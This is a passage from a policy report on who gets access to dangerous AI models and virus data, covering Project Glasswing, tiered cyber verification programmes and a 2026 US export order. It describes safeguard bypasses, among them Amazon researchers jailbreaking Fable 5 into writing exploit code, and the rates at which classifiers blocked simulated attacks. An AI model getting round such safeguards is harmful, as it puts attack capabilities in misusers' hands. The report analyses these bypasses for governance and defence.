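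That last result supports the proposal but also shows its main weakness, which is that data a developer leaves out can be added back later if it is still online, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. The proposed rules cover only new data, so they would not restrict the virus sequences already on the internet. They also assume that models need laboratory measurements to learn what makes a virus dangerous, but some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* favours the controls but argues that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm that the controls would provide a meaningful delay.

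Supporters of open science worry that access controls would hinder legitimate research. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. That helps once officials recognize the outbreak, but the earliest data matter most before anyone knows how serious it is. Automatically exempting data on any newly discovered human virus would be safer, even though this would sometimes release data that later proved dangerous.

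### Who gets an answer

Copyright holders gain the most from the existing methods. A publisher can use a public summary to decide whether to ask for payment or go to court, and a court-ordered search can establish which works a developer used. Authors without millions of dollars for a lawsuit have to join a group claim or rely on the summary alone.

A summary of the training data is of little use to evaluators checking whether their test questions leaked into it, because no company would list leaked questions in a summary. Searching the data would be more useful, but evaluators have no legal right to do so, and a search on the developer's machines could reveal the questions to the developer. Proof-of-Training-Data would help evaluators mainly by showing that the data they searched was most of what the developer trained on.

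The same method suits biosecurity officials better, because they care about whole categories of data. An auditor would have a fair chance of noticing if a developer had secretly trained a model on a large collection of virus genomes. For the most dangerous data, controlling access beforehand is more useful than discovering afterwards that a model was trained on it.

Private individuals can learn the least about training data. A summary may show that a dataset contains personal information, but not whether any of it is theirs, and Proof-of-Training-Data cannot detect something as small as a single photograph. They can ask the developer whether the dataset includes their information, and European privacy law generally requires it to reply, but they have no way to check the answer.

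## How do developers decide who may use a powerful model first?

AI developers offer their most capable models first to organisations whose software or services many people depend on, then to applicants who can show who they are and why they need the model. The developer writes the criteria and chooses the applicants, sometimes together with a government. In 2026 early access gave people who defend computer systems a head start of several months, but they found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar system for the most dangerous virus data, which scientists would need approval to use.

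### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, then the full weights in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers about nine months to study the risks, but it protected against misuse of the full model for only about six months, because in August two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

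Staged release only postpones the copy problem. If serious misuse had begun in December 2019, OpenAI could not have taken the weights back. In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, give different people different permissions, and cut off anyone who abuses them. Users can't get around the refusals by retraining the model, and the developer can reverse its decisions about access. But users depend on the developer's continued goodwill and usually have to let it see what they do.

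### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

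An attacker with the same model could have done the same. Anthropic said in its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent this. It also expected other companies to build similar models soon. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, defenders would have lost the time they had to prepare.

It therefore gave the model to a small group under the name Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, so none needed a copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* puts the price at $25 per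 million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new partners included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

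### Finding flaws and fixing them

A head start helps only if patches reach users before attackers get a similar model. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

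By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the figure comes from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published what share of the flaws the partners have fixed. So outsiders can't tell how much safer the partners' software has become.

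The evidence is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on the dashboard where it also posts hashes of undisclosed flaws. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the May totals for reports and patches.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
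|---|---|---|
| Findings, mostly unconfirmed | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had told them about. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Also, some maintainers had only just received their reports, and the usual deadline is 90 days.

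The larger problem is that most findings had not reached a maintainer. In May Anthropic had still not reported 827 confirmed serious flaws, more than the 530 it had reported. On 8 October it said its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers were also short of time. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

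The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, with only 15 added between 8 September and 2 November. These figures come from the public ledger of individual flaws, which Anthropic updates only occasionally. On the dashboard, patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Anthropic should explain the gap, but 12% is the fairer measure of how maintainers responded, because they can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck is still right about the trend, because even on the dashboard's figures, Anthropic added more than 50 findings for every new patch in those two months.

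Delay can also make a report worthless. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws independently, some attackers probably can too.

Many of the flaws were also less serious than they first appeared. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves, which saves time for Anthropic's reviewers but takes up the maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on the other nine. One project may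 not be typical, but the result shows how much sorting a volunteer may have to do to find a few small flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to the total number its partners have fixed, because an attacker couldn't use that number to find the remaining flaws.

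Companies fix their own code faster. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own software, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. That was more than 20 times the number of known patches from the open-source scan, although the flaws may have been less serious. This suggests that early access helps most when the organisation that gets the model can also change the code.

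### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class under two names. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

Anthropic built Fable's safeguards around classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so most biology questions went to the weaker model, but the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a brief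 test.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement except during a period when a US government order took both models offline. It released version 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public version is now allowed to find software flaws but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. The model now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens under either name, about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

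Since June, vetted users have had to wait for new versions no less than the public, because Anthropic announces both names on the same day. Their advantage is in what the model will do for them. Anthropic measured this in October with Claude Opus 5.5, another model it offers with different safeguards for different users. It set the model ten simulated cyberattacks and ran each one five times at each level of access:

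- For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- For users with Defense Access, the lowest vetted tier, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded.
- For users with Red Team Access, the next tier up, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

The last result, 68%, is the same as the model's success rate with no safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers may therefore do little to stop a determined attack by someone it has approved for Red Team Access, and safety depends mainly on having approved the right people.

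Developers can also give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, where customers submit their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. It is also helping other security companies build the model into their products on similar terms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users can't type their own requests to the model. The structured transparency framework has a similar example, a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is inside. Attackers can also use a list of flaws, so the method works only if customers can't scan code that other people rely on.

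### How developers vet users

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme to form a three-tier Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules in detail:

- *Defense Access* is for work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
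- *Red Team Access* adds authorised simulated attacks and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They must state that they carry out background checks and use logins that resist phishing. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks but is currently taking longer.
- *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, and existing Glasswing partners moved into this tier automatically.

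A small security firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can show a recent piece of work. It then needs separate approval to use the model for clients, who may see only the finished results. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a neutral body to hear appeals about access to virus data, but here Anthropic both sells the model and makes the final decision on access.

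Anthropic runs a similar programme for life scientists, who need the biology safeguards lifted. It chose the first participants together with the US government.

OpenAI let in a broader group from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and added tiers on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and was focusing more on checking who uses its models than on restricting the models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the best tools still required a separate application, which made the scheme more similar to Anthropic's than it sounded.

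OpenAI has published an example of how approval changes what a user receives. It asked GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system flags the request or offers a safer alternative, such as a program that checks whether a website has the flaw. For an approved user, the model builds a vulnerable test site and writes the exploit.

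Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program gives priority to governments, critical services and widely used technology platforms. They can use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, and a tool that writes and checks patches. Google also limited a general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users when it introduced the model in late October, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

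| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Fairwind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals and security teams | Google Cloud customers, governments and security partners |
| Identity checks | Photo ID or business registration, plus proof of security work in the higher tiers | Photo ID, plus a further application for the best tools | Background checks on the organisation |
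| Permitted uses | Defence, with authorised attacks in the higher tiers | Security work, with fewer refusals in the higher tiers | Defence and academic research, including authorised simulated attacks |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, with some exceptions | OpenAI monitors use and may add restrictions where it can't | Partners must track their own employees' use |

The companies differ most in who watches for misuse. A partner that has to track its own staff can keep its code private from Google, but it may be slow to report an employee who breaks the rules. Anthropic can more easily notice a pattern of misuse across many customers, which is one reason it requires most Mythos users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Banks and hospitals may not want to share that data, so Anthropic is developing a system that runs the checks on data stored in the customer's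 own cloud.

### Who misses out and who gains

The case for vetted access is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find and fix as many as possible, then wait for users to install the patches. Giving everyone an unrestricted model on the same day would therefore favour attackers. Starting with the largest software suppliers also makes sense, because a patch to a common operating system protects even users who don't know about the programme.

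However, the same criterion excludes most of the organisations that need help. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but by June it had admitted about 200. A hospital that runs unusual software gains nothing when Microsoft fixes Windows more quickly. Patches can even make organisations that are slow to install them less safe for a while, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw in the old version.

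Poorer countries have more reason to complain. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the Financial Times named 15 countries with new partners in June. India was the only one that isn't rich. In September Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, but said it was working with the government to include others. People in other countries still benefit from safer browsers and operating systems, but nobody there could use the model to check a local bank's software or a government's tax system.

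Small firms and independent researchers are better off than they were in April. An individual with a paid account can now apply for Defense Access, which covers most of what someone needs to protect their own systems. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. This is a loss because independent researchers find many flaws, but individuals are harder for Anthropic to check and have no employer to supervise them.

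The chosen partners also gain commercially. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and they could use Mythos Preview months before smaller competitors could apply for anything similar. According to unwire.hk, the consultancy Booz Allen said that one analyst with the model reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, whereas comparable reviews used to take a larger team months. If that is typical, a rival without access would struggle to match Booz Allen's prices. Developers benefit too, because a security team that builds its work around one company's restricted model has a reason to stay a customer. This does not show that the developers chose partners for commercial reasons, but their explanations for their choices would be easier to believe if someone without a stake in the sales reviewed those choices.

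### How long the head starts lasted

Vetting has reportedly failed at least once, when an unauthorised group got access to Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch, according to a headline on the technology site VKTR. In a larger access programme, thieves have more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe, and photo ID is weak protection against either.

The bigger threat to a head start is that someone else builds a similar model. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to do so within six to 12 months. By November the gap was already small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, while Mythos 5.1, then two months old, scored 61.7%. The two companies' models faced different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with safeguards on, scored 67.6%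 with them off.

| What only selected users had | Restricted from | Open to the public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 model | February 2019 | November 2019 (replica in August) | Nearly nine months, or six until the replica |
| A Mythos-class model for ordinary work | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Nine weeks |
| A Mythos-class model that finds software flaws | 7 April 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 21 weeks |
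| A Mythos-class model that writes exploits | 7 April 2026 | Still restricted in early December | Eight months so far |

Defenders had 21 weeks to find and patch flaws before the public could search for them with a similar Claude model. By the end of that period, maintainers of open-source software had patched only about 420 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The continuing restriction on exploits gives defenders more time, but only until a developer releases the weights of a comparable model or somebody finds a reliable way around the safeguards.

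## What happens when a government chooses who gets access?

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then persuaded OpenAI to offer its newest model only to customers that officials had approved. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. By August the government had written rules for later releases, but it showed them only to the companies involved. The government had good reasons to test these models before others could use them. Those reasons give much less support for deciding who else gets access, and hardly any for keeping the rules secret.

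### The executive order of 2 June

Developers had previously chosen their own early users, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the government a part in the choice. It sets out a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
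2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The government had considered a 90-day review period, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Officials can still restrict a model under another law, and they did so ten days later.

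The test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus more dangerous would fall outside the process.

Mondaq expected the scheme to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damaging its reputation and drawing the attention of national security officials. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he warned that it set no clear criteria for which models it covered and let the government help choose who could use them. He thought officials could use such broad discretion against particular companies.

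### How an export order shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

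The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

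Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from using abilities they could easily get elsewhere.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's findings alone did not justify the order. But they come from the company that the order harmed. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, and officials may have had reasons that the tests don't address. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an alleged link to China whose role in the affair remained unclear.

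The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for that fear, but finds that the department went beyond its past practice in three ways:

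- It seems to have treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only weights.
- It treated the use of a model over a network as an export. The department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of remote access to software, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let it control such access.
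- It used rules about the intelligence services of particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

The change on remote use could have the widest effects. If remote use counts as export, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers needs the same licence as one that hands over the weights. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

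On 26 June the department let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said that CAISI, the US government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

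Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the lifting of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to cooperate in a letter seen by Reuters. The executive order had presented early access as voluntary for developers. Anthropic had been giving the government some access before June, but it made these wider commitments while its best models were off the market.

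Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it argues that a law should set the procedure, and that the procedure should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The digital rights group EFF complains that the government singled out one company, since other models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary scheme.

### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

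On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. There were around 20 partners, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisation they were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in the selection process OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

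OpenAI rated the model below its highest risk level for hacking. The model found bugs in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a general release, but said such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from users, including partners abroad and people who defend computer systems.

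CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got access to the model on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. Quartz (2026) reported that the Trump administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model.

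The official was right that no licence existed. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after a government order had taken a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls this an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Such a regime can be worse for a company than a formal one, because a company refused a formal licence usually receives a written decision that it can challenge in court, while a company that receives unfavourable "feedback" has little to appeal against.

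In July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that developers' partner lists, including Glasswing's, would need explicit government approval. The White House again replied that it did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily. By October Anthropic was openly reviewing applications for its least restricted cybersecurity tier together with the government.

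### The rules that only the companies have read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with about a dozen companies, including those three, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that nobody outside the process would see the framework.

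The order says the framework should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and what the government may do with a model. Leaks have added a few details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), also from 4 August, reports that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model, and involves officials from several parts of the administration.

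The government will review closed models but exempt open-weight ones, according to a New York Times report summarised by SmarterX. This is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government does not have to share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified. That is true of most government paperwork, but the framework is unusual because it affects who can use a product that hundreds of millions of people rely on.

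The secrecy also makes it unclear how to become a trusted partner. Fortune (2026) reports that the list of partners is not public, and Axios could not establish who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could. A water company can apply to a developer's own programme, and some of these programmes have published criteria. But it can't find out what the government looks for, whether officials considered it, or why they turned it down. The June order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and these organisations are among the least likely to have a contact in the White House.

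On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could entrench the biggest firms' models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

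The complaint is convincing for a small company with a closed model close to the threshold. OpenAI can plan a launch around a 30-day review, while the small company may learn that it needs a review only after it has promised customers a date. The complaint is weaker for open-source developers if the reported exemption is real, although they can't read its terms or know how long it will last. But few small companies train models this capable. The secrecy may do more harm to small security firms that want early access and compete with partners the government has already approved.

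Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power, filed freedom of information requests for the framework on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It wants the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they agreed to and the legal authority for the scheme. The group argues in its complaint (2026) that the records will lose much of their value within weeks, because new models are already going through the review. TechRadar reports that the group is asking a court to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records, so its case does not cover the secret test.

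The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The accord that AI companies signed at the White House later that month concerns how they control their own models and does not settle who gets early access.

### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it limited the model to US organisations. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, did not get it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access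 to the newest models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times.

A likely explanation emerged three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The report came as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official said the government wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

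The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", but UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps the Americans finished their tests first both times. If so, the policy allowed British testing before release, and there was no need to exclude the institute.

Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* (2026), a Greek account of the Politico report, says the companies had to choose between excluding UK AISI, one of the world's best-resourced government testers, and annoying the White House. UK AISI can use a model like any other customer once it is on sale, but by then its tests are too late to help the developer fix weaknesses before release.

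That loss affects Americans too. UK AISI had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so a second group of expert testers is useful to the country that built the model. Giving them access carries some risk, because someone could steal an account or a secret from each extra tester. But a British laboratory that already handles sensitive material adds little to that risk compared with the roughly 100 organisations that got Mythos 5 in June.

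In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph report carried in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

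In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The EU's AI Act gives its regulator legal power to test models, but UK AISI tests them under voluntary agreements. A request from the US government was enough to interrupt those agreements, which resumed when it changed its mind.

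### Seeing a model first, choosing its users and keeping the rules secret

In these cases, the US government looked at models before other people could, influenced who else got them, and kept its rules secret. Its defenders and critics often argue about all three at once, although each needs its own justification.

Governments have strong reasons to see a model first. They have intelligence about attackers that developers lack, and they run systems that a new model may be able to break into. A month's notice gives them time to run tests and make the most urgent repairs. It isn't enough to secure the whole country, given how slowly open-source maintainers have patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them. It also delays access for companies and researchers who defend other systems.

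Giving the NSA the first look creates another risk. The agency hacks foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it could keep a newly found flaw for its own use instead of having it fixed. The June order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public can't judge those limits because they belong in the unpublished framework.

Early testing did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5 either. US officials had helped to test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch, then acted against it three days afterwards because of a report from another company. They had no agreed way to judge how serious that report was. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would score a jailbreak on four questions:

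- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first question, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. A published scale like this would give officials a reason to leave minor jailbreaks alone and make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious one.

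Letting the government choose the other users needs a different argument, because a test can show that a model is dangerous if misused but not who would misuse it. The government has some advantages over developers in making this choice. It may know that foreign spies have infiltrated a company, and it has less reason to favour large customers because it has no AI model to sell. It can also put a hospital ahead of a bank that would pay more.

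But officials have interests of their own. Axios reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed disdain for Anthropic, and TechRadar mentions that President Trump tried to blacklist the company. Londoño's warning about discretion deserves to be taken seriously because a company that expects officials to hold a grudge may avoid criticising them. Still, neither fact shows that dislike motivated the June order, which ended quickly and was followed by a similar request to OpenAI.

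Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The June order covered Canadian lawyers and Anthropic engineers as well as Chinese spies, and a spy could have evaded it by using an American's account. After the order, the European Commission called security a shared problem and said that measures should not discriminate against partners. Allies run much of the same software as Americans, so when a defender in London reports a flaw, the resulting patch can protect Americans too.

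Control over who uses a model can also become control over what it says. People use general-purpose models to write, do research and prepare court cases, and the June order took Fable 5 away from all of them because it might help a few hackers. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant only security, and the changes Anthropic described all concern hacking. But a government that can hold back a model until it suits the national interest could use the same power to influence what the model says about politics. A law that allowed restrictions only for specified dangerous abilities, and let companies challenge them in court, would make that much harder.

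Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test itself, and the argument gets weaker for other parts of the system:

| Part of the system | Who is likely to know it now | What publication would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The government | Developers could train models on them |
| Threshold for a covered model | The government, and developers and researchers it chooses to tell | A developer could aim just below it |
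| Names of trusted partners | The government and the developers | Thieves would know whose accounts to steal |
| Criteria for choosing partners | The government and perhaps the participating companies | Some applicants could tailor their answers |
| Limits on the government's own use of a model | The government and the participating companies | Very little |

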